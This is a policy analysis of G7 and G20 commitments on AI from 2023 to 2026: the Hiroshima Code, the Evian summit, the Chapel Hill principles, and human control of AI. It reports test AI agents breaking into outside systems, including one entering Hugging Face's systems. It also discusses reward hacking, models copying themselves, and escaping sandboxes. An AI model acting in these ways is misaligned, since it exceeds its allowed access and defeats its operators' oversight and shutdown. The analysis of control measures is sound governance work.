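The ministers introduced the first group of risks with "for example", so they did not mean their list to be complete. They also acknowledged the Hiroshima Process and did not withdraw the Code's longer list. Still, it is odd that they named fewer catastrophic risks in 2026 than their predecessors did in 2023, when AI models were much weaker.

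The G7 promised little about the risks it named. It called it "essential" to take a pro-innovation approach, to make sure that governments understand advanced AI, and to use technology to build resilience, but set no deadline or budget for any of these. It commended the revised reporting framework and welcomed the March 2026 action plan for spreading the Hiroshima Process. Its firmest promises were to discuss risk assessment and ways to detect AI-generated content. France offered an open-source tool that runs several detectors on the same item so that users can compare the results.

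Ministers touched on a problem that the Hiroshima Code does not address, the deliberate publication of model weights, in a "Vision" on AI openness. The document aims to clarify the terms, since developers use "open" for anything from a downloadable file of weights to a full release of code and data, and these carry different risks. The ministers presented openness mainly as good for science and growth, and mentioned managing "possible risks" without describing any.

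### The talks on comparing risk assessments

The most useful promise in the Paris declaration may be that ministers will start discussions, before the end of the French presidency, on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to understand and compare. A risk assessment framework is an organisation's method for deciding which dangers to test for, how to test for them, and what to do about the results.

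Suppose two companies each report that their new model adds little to the risk of biological weapons. The first gave its model to trained biologists for a month, with the safeguards switched off. The second asked its model multiple-choice questions with the safeguards on. Both reports may be honest, but the first is far better evidence, and a government that sees only the conclusions cannot tell which is stronger. To compare them, it would need to know at least who did the testing, what tasks they set, which safeguards were active and what result would have counted as dangerous.

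The ministers wanted the talks to include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group of government-backed bodies that test AI was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The stated goal is "mutual understanding and comparability", which is well short of a common standard, because comparable frameworks can still allow very different levels of danger. But governments could hardly agree on a limit before they agreed on how to measure, so the talks are a sensible place to start. The ministers also hoped the talks would promote innovation and AI adoption, perhaps because a company that sells in several countries would rather explain its tests once.

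### The American order of 12 June

The Evian summit opened on 15 June 2026. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models to that date. On 12 June, the American government intervened, citing national security.

Reports of the order differ slightly. According to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), Anthropic said the government required it to keep foreigners from using the two models. Bitter writes that the government ordered the company to suspend the models, and that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. Both could be right if Anthropic could not quickly tell American users from foreign ones. Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) describes an executive order covering America's latest AI models in general, but the news reports mention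 only an instruction to Anthropic.

Cybersecurity specialists had reason for concern because Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) explains. The Hiroshima Code covers how a developer should test and secure such a model, but not whether a government should let its allies use it.

The order alarmed those allies for a different reason. Their companies and public services had begun to depend on American models, and they now saw that Washington could cut them off at a moment's notice, "just like everyone else", as Bertuzzi and colleagues put it. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the French view that withholding the models could also be dangerous, because governments needed strong tools to protect their energy, water, communications and health networks.

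### The session with the company heads

On 17 June, the last day of the summit, the leaders had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Kirton counts it as the G7's second formal session between leaders and private companies, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended, as did Meta's chief AI officer. SecurityWeek also lists the heads of smaller companies from the other members: Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (United Kingdom). Canada's Cohere also attended, and Bitter lists one company from India. He sees the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted their own AI industries. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the leaders that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable.

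Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance of countries to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but the lunch produced nothing binding. Gomez said participants agreed that "we need something".

President Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, went further that afternoon. He announced that a number of democracies would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" over the coming months, to set common standards for frontier models (the most capable ones) and share information about security. Ministers were to finalise this work at a meeting in September. Macron also read out the titles of the nine statements that the leaders had adopted, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer. None was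 about AI, so the platform was based on the host's account of a conversation rather than on an adopted statement.

### "Trusted partners"

The leaders also discussed a more immediate response to the order of 12 June. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters about a possible scheme that would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to advanced American models despite the ban on foreigners (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). They discussed it largely at the opening dinner, mainly with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A partner might be a country or a company, according to a source in The Jerusalem Post (2026). Partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

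The idea would let Washington keep control over who used the models while its allies went on using them. But the allies' access would still depend on American consent, so the arrangement would repair the damage done by one order without preventing another. It also addresses only who may use a model, and limiting access to trusted users does not make a model less likely to malfunction.

The leaders left the scheme out of their economic statement, which contained their other AI decisions from that week. Macron said after the summit that he expected progress on access within weeks. In mid-July, Bitter still described the scheme as a reported initiative. The published account of the G7 digital ministers' AI talks in October covered risks and incidents but did not mention trusted partners. There is no good evidence that the scheme had become a formal G7 arrangement by December 2026, although governments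 could have settled access privately, country by country.

### What the leaders asked officials to do

One paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains the only written AI tasks for finance and cybersecurity officials. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including those in the financial sector, with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They were also to consider productivity and jobs.

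The leaders asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", in light of the new frontier models. The group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. It had already urged governments in October 2025 to watch for new cyber risks from AI, so the leaders were asking it to continue that work. They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the existing G7 groups.

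Turning to financial officials first made sense because banks depend on old, closely connected software, and a model that finds flaws quickly could threaten many of them at once. But "further discuss" is a weak instruction, and the leaders set no deadline and asked for no report. They were stricter that same week in their call on child safety online, where they told ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of the year.

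### Where "impartial evaluations" comes from

Read alone, Bitter's analysis suggests that Evian achieved much more. He writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models. If that referred to frontier models, it would be the strongest G7 promise on testing since the Hiroshima Code.

The words come from the call on child safety, where the G7 leaders wrote that science and policymaking benefit from these things "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter leaves out that purpose. The call covers chatbots used by children, deepfakes, age checks and recommendation systems, but does not mention weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or loss of control.

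The verb also differs. The leaders wrote that policy "benefits from" impartial evaluation, which does not commit them to carrying it out. They added that they would work with others "to support this research and evaluations", but this modest promise is about children. The analysis correctly quotes the task for the cyber expert group, and that task does concern frontier models.

### The autumn talks and the summer's incidents

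In the summer of 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems. By September, governments were discussing AI risk with more urgency. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to G7 counterparts on 22 September about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's financial system.

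The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. France then issued a chair's statement on AI security. A presidency publishes such a statement in its own name, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than the joint declaration of May. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes the statement in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

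France named unintended behaviour by AI systems that could lead to loss of control, a danger the May declaration had left out. Ministers discussed what developers could do about risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. They also saw a need for G7 members to co-ordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them. This is the closest the G7 has come to responding to the summer's break-ins, but it is a cautious response. The account mentions no particular incident or company and describes no procedure for one government to warn another.

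The meeting also slightly advanced the talks on risk assessment. According to the statement, members' approaches were converging, and members could draw on work by the testing network, the OECD, the Hiroshima reporting framework and international standards bodies. The account does not describe any shared method resulting from the talks.

The ministers did not adopt Canada's board either. The statement listed a dedicated high-level group as one option for closer co-ordination, especially when a serious development in frontier AI moves quickly. The case for such a group is that the G7's existing channels overlap. Four of them could deal with an AI incident: a digital working group, a group for national cybersecurity agencies, the financial cyber expert group, and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. If an AI agent broke into a bank in another country, all four might have reason to handle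 it, and nobody would clearly be in charge.

Macron pursued more specific promises outside the G7. On 9 November he gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, company leaders and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The resulting Paris Call cites the Hiroshima Process and the Evian lunch, but it is not a G7 text. It restores the word "safe" before "secure". Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format.

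The signatures on the Paris call show why the G7 had not written it itself. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries that signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only Canada and France belong to the G7. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. The American government did not, though the text remained open to others. The French safety group CeSIA complained that even this call was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

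### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027. The high-level group and the talks on risk assessment will then depend heavily on whether the American government wants them. It cut back the G20's agenda when it took over that presidency, and in Paris it resisted stronger language on data centres. But it also thought two AI models dangerous enough to keep from its closest allies, so it may well want the G7 to discuss security, though perhaps not what it used to call safety.

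The United Kingdom will chair the G20 in the same year. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 after the Paris talks. It would need the consent of China and Russia there, as well as the United States.

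## What has the G20 agreed on AI?

The G20 has written nothing as detailed as the Hiroshima Code. In 2023, 2024 and 2025 its leaders reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles, listed safety among the matters that "must be addressed", and gave growing attention to poorer countries' access to the technology. In September 2026, under the American presidency, G20 ministers focused on speeding up the adoption of new technologies. The published text of the resulting Carolina Principles leans towards existing rules, but it contains no agreement not to create AI regulators, although several news reports said it did.

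### New Delhi and Rio de Janeiro

In New Delhi in September 2023, G20 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the G20 AI Principles. They also listed eleven issues that "must be addressed" to ensure responsible AI, including human rights, accountability, bias, privacy, safety and "appropriate human oversight". They did not specify who must address them or how. They promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks". Their main promise on development was to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' 2030 targets on poverty, health and other issues.

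Brazil, which held the presidency in 2024, made inequality its main focus. In Maceió that September, the G20's digital ministers discussed AI "for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction" (G20, 2024). They warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries and called for co-operation on training and technology transfer, according to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*.

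At the Rio summit in November, G20 leaders kept the New Delhi list almost word for word and added data governance. They replaced "responsible" AI with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the phrase the G7 had used for the Hiroshima Process. They also wanted regulation to "limit risks", which is slightly firmer than taking risks into account.

The Rio leaders recognised a role for the United Nations in AI co-operation, alongside other bodies. The New Delhi passage on AI had not mentioned the UN. The change matters most to countries outside the G7 and the OECD, because they have a seat at the UN. The leaders also reaffirmed the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, so the OECD's work was no longer the only basis for the G20's position. They encouraged companies to consult workers when introducing AI, and welcomed a plan by labour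 ministers to write guidelines for its use at work.

### Johannesburg

South Africa's presidency set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and its summit on 22 and 23 November 2025 went furthest on access. G20 leaders welcomed an "AI for Africa Initiative", a voluntary platform for co-operation between the G20 and the African Union (G20, 2025). They encouraged access to computing power, training, good datasets and infrastructure in African countries, as well as "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". They noted a new UNESCO facility that helps governments write AI policies.

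These aims are more practical than anything in the New Delhi passage, since a country without computing power or trained people can do little with a set of principles. But contributions to the African effort are voluntary, and the leaders specified no amount of money or computing power. Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments on climate action* (2025) reports that the presidency called the declaration "more than words", but whether that was true for AI depended on later donations.

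| Subject | New Delhi, 2023 | Rio, 2024 | Johannesburg, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed, with UNESCO's Recommendation | Reaffirmed |
| Kind of AI wanted | "Responsible" | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | As in Rio |
| Matters that "must be addressed" | Eleven, including safety and human oversight | The same eleven, plus data governance | As in Rio |
| Regulation | "Pro-innovation", taking risks into account | "Pro-innovation", limiting risks | No "pro-innovation" promise |
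| International governance of AI | More discussion promised | More discussion promised | Co-operation and discussion, without the word "governance" |
| Development and access | AI for the UN's development goals | Training and support for developing countries | Computing power, skills, data and infrastructure for Africa |
| Role of the UN | Not mentioned | Recognised | Recognised |

The three declarations hardly differ on safety. None of their AI sections mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although governments were discussing all three elsewhere by late 2023. The repeated list is useful mainly as evidence that every government that signed, including China's and Russia's, accepted safety and human oversight as subjects.

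### The American boycott

The United States did not take part in the Johannesburg summit because President Trump had told American officials to stay away, claiming that South Africa persecutes its white Afrikaner minority. The South African government denies this. The US government also objected in advance to any G20 declaration issued without its agreement. The other leaders adopted one anyway on the summit's first day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). Argentina, whose president also stayed away, would not endorse it.

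The Johannesburg declaration lacked consensus if the term means that no member objects. South Africa in effect relied on a looser meaning, that nearly everyone who attended agreed. The opening is carefully worded to cover only the leaders "who gathered in Johannesburg". In the conclusion, the leaders insisted that the G20 works by consensus, "with all members participating on an equal footing".

The US boycott weakened the sentence on safety less than the rest of the AI section, because the Biden administration had accepted nearly the same sentence in New Delhi and Rio. The African initiative and the UNESCO facility were new, and neither had American support. The United States held the next presidency and left both out of its own texts.

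### What ministers adopted in Chapel Hill

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, hosted the meeting. Speakers included Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The ministers adopted three texts: the Carolina Principles, a longer ministerial statement, and a set of "AI Prosperity Objectives" about skills.

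Lutnick announced that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). His count is puzzling, because the G20 has nineteen countries and two unions, and the United States had excluded South Africa. The ministers are again more careful, calling themselves the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill".

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) contains 24 principles, grouped by stage: seven on research, eight on testing and commercialisation, and nine on adoption. Ministers "support" the principles and "aim to" carry them out flexibly and in line with national circumstances, which is weaker than a commitment.

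The principles never mention AI by name. Kratsios argued that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem" (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). He has a point about much of the work, such as funding research or approving a trial, which is similar for drones, batteries and software. But the comparison is less helpful for an AI agent that takes actions its developer did not intend, because batteries do not pose that problem.

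The recommendations on research are mostly uncontroversial: governments should fund basic science, simplify grant applications and share what they learn from failed projects. The recommendations on testing include regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision while the regulator suspends some of its rules. They also include prizes for solving specific technical problems and government purchases that create a first market for a new product.

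Ministers wrote that supervised testing environments "carry lower risk" and therefore deserve consideration for faster approval. This principle looks doubtful after the summer of 2026, because supervision lowers the risk only if it can contain the product. Weeks before the ministers' statement, an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a test.

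### Did they agree to create no new AI regulators?

A White House official told Reuters before the meeting that the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, called this approach procedural because Washington was trying to prevent the creation of any body that could write rules.

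Some reports presented what the United States had requested as what the G20 had agreed. Before the meeting, *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* (Hürriyet Daily News, citing Bloomberg) described the Carolina Principles as a policy committing governments to avoid new regulatory bodies. After the meeting, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (Bloomberg, in The Star) still said that the document "calls on" governments to avoid such bodies.

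The adopted text has no such clause. These are the provisions that come closest:

- Governments aim to apply existing rules for each sector to new technologies, "where appropriate", because the regulators already know the field and have powers of enforcement (III.1).
- They aim to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", filling gaps and not duplicating protections (III.2).
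- They aim to rely on existing law "where possible", and to give regulators some freedom to find a route for products that do not fit (III.3).

All three concern rules, and none forbids creating a new body to enforce them. A government could create an AI agency and remain within the principles, as long as existing law did not already cover the agency's work. The most likely explanation is that the United States asked for more than other members would accept, and journalists based their reports on that request. There is no public record of which members objected.

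The preference for existing regulators makes sense for many uses of AI. A medical regulator, for example, would probably oversee software that reads X-rays better than an AI agency with no doctors on its staff, because it already knows how to judge evidence from clinical trials and can order a recall.

Sector-by-sector regulation works less well for a general-purpose model. A model that finds software flaws could endanger banks, hospitals and power stations at the same time, but each regulator would oversee only its own sector and might have no authority over how the developer tests the model before release. A government could fairly call this a gap and write new rules for it. Kratsios gave the example of drone deliveries, which needed new rules because aviation law was not designed for large fleets of small unmanned aircraft.

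Under another principle, governments should revise requirements that no longer suit the technology in use (III.5). The American hosts probably had looser requirements in mind, but the wording applies equally to rules that have become too weak.

### The cost of delay

Under principle III.6, governments aim to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when they evaluate regulation. The opportunity cost is what people lose by getting a product late or not at all.

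Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require six more months of testing for a medical AI tool that would prevent 200 deaths a year. About 100 people would die because of the delay. But the tool may have a hidden fault that would kill 600 people before anyone noticed, and the tests would find it. If the chance of a fault is 10%, testing would save 60 lives on average, so the regulator should release the tool now; if it is 20%, testing would save 120, so the regulator should wait.

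Regulators tend to overlook the harm done by waiting, because the people a product would have helped are harder to identify than the victims of a bad one. So the principle corrects a real bias. But the answer in the example depends on the chance of a fault, which nobody knows well before testing. For the most advanced AI models, the size of the possible harm is also unknown, and some of it might be irreversible.

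The Carolina Principles also include a principle for one side of this calculation but none telling governments to consider the downsides of adopting a technology too early. The phrase "among other factors" allows governments to consider them, and ministers mention risk management in general terms elsewhere, but a company that wanted faster approval could quote more of the text than a regulator who wanted more tests.

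### The ministerial statement and the skills objectives

In their statement, the ministers of the G20 (2026) covered six subjects:

- **Policy for innovation.** Ministers summarised the Carolina Principles and undertook to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" them. They also mentioned protecting people from risks, but named none.
- **AI in public services.** They would choose promising uses, run pilots, measure the results and expand what works, in areas such as health, education and transport.
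- **Skills.** They supported apprenticeships, retraining and lessons about AI suited to children's ages.
- **Intellectual property.** They recognised both the consent of rights holders and the legal exceptions that AI developers rely on, and left each country to settle the conflict through its own legal process.
- **Standards.** They wanted to use AI to compare technical standards between trading partners, and to improve the science of measuring AI.
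- **Supply chains.** They sought to address trade barriers, including compulsory technology transfer and "unnecessary data localization mandates", which require companies to store data inside a country.

The part on public services is the most practical. Ministers said they "will pursue practical measures" to buy, adapt and deploy AI, and they want a measure of success for each pilot. A government that followed this advice would find out whether its new system worked.

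The part on standards is weaker. Ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs", and that competition, alongside standards, can help produce secure and trustworthy models. Competition should reward a model that writes good code or gives useful answers. It does much less to discourage a model that helps a customer attack somebody else, because the model is chosen by the satisfied customer, not the victim.

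In Maceió in 2024, digital ministers asked for more technology transfer to developing countries. In Chapel Hill, ministers treated transfer that was not voluntary as a trade barrier. The two positions are compatible, but the emphasis moved from the countries that want the technology to the companies that own it.

The G20 ministers' separate *AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) set out nine aims for AI education and training, ranging from school lessons and apprenticeships to doctoral programmes paid for by industry. Companies, universities and research institutions can support these aims through a voluntary "AI Prosperity Compact". None of the aims has a target number or date.

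The objectives cover preparing people for new jobs in detail but include no income support for those who lose old ones. They also set a lower standard for employers than the Rio declaration, in which leaders encouraged companies to consult workers about new technology. The ministers in Chapel Hill promoted "clear communication" about it, which employers can provide without consulting workers.

### How governments read the result

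American officials presented the outcome as both a success for growth and a modest agreement. Lutnick spoke of "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Kratsios said the principles would work "within any legal system". On the opening day, he had told ministers that adopting them did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, 2026). That assurance probably made the text easier to accept, but it also limits what the United States can demand from those who accepted it.

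Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said that the EU was eager to boost innovation. She also warned about the recent attacks by rogue AI models and thought governments should prepare for such attacks together. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries", she added. The EU already had its own AI Act, and it could support the Chapel Hill texts without changing that law because they included phrases such as "where appropriate" and "consistent with applicable legal frameworks". Canada's delegation had planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". The texts use "trust" and "trustworthy" throughout but hardly mention safety.

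China supported the texts too, though the press accounts of the agreement quote no Chinese official, and its embassy in Washington had not answered Reuters' questions before the meeting. The Star reported that, in the same week, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI. Beijing may have liked the ministers' call to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" because it supports China's freedom to regulate AI as it chooses. Russia could accept the text for the same reason.

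Stan points out that governments cite the G20's language when they act at home. A minister can now quote the preference for existing rules to oppose a national AI agency, or the sentence on gaps to support one, so the principles may influence domestic arguments without settling them.

### Do the new texts still build on the OECD principles?

The ministerial statement and the skills objectives both "acknowledge" the G20 AI Principles, which ministers copied from the OECD in 2019. That is weaker than "reaffirmed", the verb leaders used in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Carolina Principles do not mention the G20 AI Principles, and none of the three Chapel Hill texts names the OECD or the UN. The table compares the ten G20 principles with all three texts.

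| G20 AI Principle, 2019 | In the Chapel Hill texts? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Partly | Growth and shared benefits, but nothing on protecting nature |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Partly | "Human-centric", privacy and "fundamental freedoms", but not human rights, democratic values or human oversight |
| Transparency and explainability | Barely | AI literacy and communication at work, but no explanations of a system's output and no way to challenge it |
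| Robustness, security and safety | Partly | Security and reliability, but no aim to make AI systems safe |
| Accountability | Barely | Public institutions only, with nothing for developers |
| Investment in research | Yes | Much more detail than in 2019 |
| Data, computing and connectivity | Yes | The same aim |
| Policy that leaves room for experiment | Yes | Much more detail, especially on sandboxes |
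| Skills and jobs | Yes | Nine objectives on training |
| International co-operation | Yes | The same aim, with more stress on its being voluntary |

All five recommendations to governments remain, several in greater detail, but the five principles about values remain only in part. In 2019, by contrast, G20 ministers supported the principles about values and only took note of the recommendations.

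Counting words gives a similar result. In the ministerial statement, "trustworthy" appears nine times and "safety" once, in a passage about comparing test data between trading partners. "Accountability" appears once there, in connection with public institutions, and once in the Carolina Principles, in connection with research grants. None of the three texts mentions human oversight or the natural environment. Word counts are a crude measure because ministers can pursue safety without using the word, and they did write about security, risk management and "risk-based approaches". But they did not ask developers in any of these passages to test models for dangerous abilities or keep them under human control.

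The ministers repeated and expanded the recommendations on research, experiment and skills, even though they had just acknowledged the 2019 principles and arguably had no need to repeat any of them. The omissions therefore look like a choice about priorities, or at least a sign of what the American government would accept. Still, nothing adopted in Chapel Hill cancels the 2019 text, and a later presidency could reaffirm it in full.

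AI risk still came up elsewhere in the G20. According to Stan, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers in the same week that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The finance ministers work separately from those who met in Chapel Hill, and the Chapel Hill texts do not include the warning.

### The drafts for Miami

G20 leaders meet at President Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Star reported in September that they would be asked to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but would not make them legally binding.

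As of 5 December, no draft of the declaration's AI passage was public, and most of what is known comes from Russian officials. The leaders' negotiators discussed a draft at their third meeting, in Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). In November, the Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Pankin said the text focused on economic problems and parts of it needed considerable correction, according to Monavista Daily's *Началась работа над декларацией саммита G20 в Майами* (2026).

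The Russian ambassador Marat Berdyev said in an interview that by 4 December the draft declaration was at an advanced stage but members still disagreed about trade (РИА Новости, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). Izvestia wrote that the United States wanted new trade rules that would legitimise its tariffs, and that other members were opposed. Neither report mentioned a dispute about AI, perhaps because negotiators had settled the AI passage, or only because Russian diplomats cared more about tariffs.

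Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda and saw the event as a setting for talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a preview that Global Governance Media produced with the G20 Research Group, still covers AI. It puts "super intelligence" under innovation, and its contents page lists an article by President Xi on "just, equitable" AI governance and one by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI and the G20's agenda for 2027.

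In Miami, leaders could endorse the Carolina Principles, welcome them or merely note them, and the choice of verb will matter, as it did in Osaka. They could also reaffirm the 2019 AI principles or leave them out. The trade dispute over tariffs could leave them without a joint text on AI, because members adopt a declaration as a whole. The Carolina Principles would then remain an agreement between ministers.

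## What have the two groups promised about keeping AI under human control?

The G7 and G20 have promised very little about keeping AI under human control, and most of it is in clauses a few words long. G20 leaders have listed "appropriate human oversight" among the issues to be addressed, without saying who must address it. In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 asks developers to consider whether a model could copy itself. The clearest clause about shutting a system down is in the OECD's 2024 revision of its AI principles, which is not part of the G20 AI Principles.

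### Four meanings of "control"

Governments use "human control" and "human oversight" for at least four different things:

- Approval: a person has to agree before the system acts, as when a doctor signs a prescription that software has drafted.
- Supervision: a person watches the system work and can step in.
- Override and shutdown: the operator has the technical means to correct the system, stop it or take it out of service.
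- Containment: barriers keep the system inside the computers, accounts and networks that its operators have given it.

Having one of these forms of control does not guarantee the others. An operator can watch a system and still have no way to stop it. A shutdown switch does not help if nobody notices the problem, or if a copy of the system is running somewhere else. Approval can fail even when everyone follows the rules. A clerk who must review 500 decisions an hour has about seven seconds for each, and will probably approve them all.

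"Controllability" is the usual word for people's ability to oversee, correct, override and shut down an AI system. It entered the G7's discussions in 2016, seven years before the Hiroshima Process.

### Japan's controllability principle

When the G7's ministers for information and communication technology met in Takamatsu, Japan, in April 2016, Japan handed out a list of eight principles for AI research. The third was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reproduces the list.

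According to Tsuchiya (2018), the Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 lead international talks on such guidelines as a non-binding framework, and the other countries agreed. They agreed only to the talks, not to the eight principles, and it is unclear whether they were very interested. In the transcript of the closing press conference, *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2016), Takaichi calls for work on AI principles with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The British, EU, Italian, American and German representatives talked about internet access, data flows and digital industry in their opening remarks and did not mention AI.

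Japan continued the work, and on 28 July 2017 a panel of experts convened by the ministry published a full draft, now with nine principles, for discussion at the G7 and the OECD, as the ministry announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), has a weaker controllability principle than the 2016 list. Developers no longer had to ensure controllability, only to "pay attention to" it. The draft also dropped the words "by humans" from the principle, and its commentary accepts supervision by "humans or other trustworthy AI systems".

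The commentary is still more practical than most of what the G7 and G20 have written since. It recommends that developers test a system in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a secure sandbox (an isolated computing environment), before people use it in the real world. They should also consider whether their means of control would be effective. The panel listed monitoring and warnings as forms of supervision, and shutdown, disconnection from networks and repair as countermeasures. The draft therefore covers supervision, shutdown and some containment, but not approval.

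A footnote gives examples of what the tests should look for, including reward hacking. This is when a system formally achieves its goal but defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that covers the dirt instead of removing it. The footnote cites a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, attended the Evian lunch ten years later as head of Anthropic.

However, the panel excluded development inside laboratories and sandboxes "in which security is sufficiently ensured" from the draft guidelines, partly out of respect for academic freedom. This is reasonable as long as the sandbox contains the system. If the system escapes, the guidelines start to apply only when it is too late to follow their advice on preparation.

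### What reached the OECD principles

The OECD principles do not contain the word "controllability". Their nearest equivalent in 2019 was "capacity for human determination", given as an example of a safeguard under the principle on human rights and democratic values. That placement suggests the drafters were thinking of cases such as a refused loan, where a human should be able to decide the outcome. This is closest to human approval of decisions and has little to do with stopping a machine that has started to misbehave.

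The 2024 revision replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", which adds supervision. A new clause under the safety principle calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people safely override, repair or decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

The list in the OECD clause closely resembles Japan's from 2017, but this may be a coincidence, since the OECD traced its clause to the worries about loss of control that governments discussed in 2023. The OECD clause has no equivalent of disconnection from networks, the item on Japan's list most useful for containment.

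It is also somewhat unclear who is supposed to do the overriding. In its background notes, the OECD describes the change as allowing people to override, repair or decommission systems "by human interaction", but that phrase is not in the principle that governments adopted. Read literally, the principle would allow one AI system to be in charge of shutting down another.

The clause has a broad trigger, however, because "undesired behaviour" is enough even if a system has harmed no one. The OECD also wants systems to be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle", which includes testing, so a company cannot reasonably argue that the clause applies only once customers have the product.

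### Models that copy themselves

The G7 left human oversight, override and shutdown out of the Hiroshima Code. The Code addresses containment by including models that copy themselves or train other models in its list of risks.

To copy itself, a model would need to access the file containing its weights, transfer it to other computers and start running there. It would probably also need money or stolen access to keep those computers running. Self-copying threatens every other form of control because switching off the original would not stop the copies, and the developer might not know where they were.

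Training other models is different because developers do it deliberately, using existing models to write training data, grade answers and produce code for the next model. A flaw in the first model could pass into the second unnoticed, or the process could move too fast for people to check. The Code does not distinguish routine use from dangerous use.

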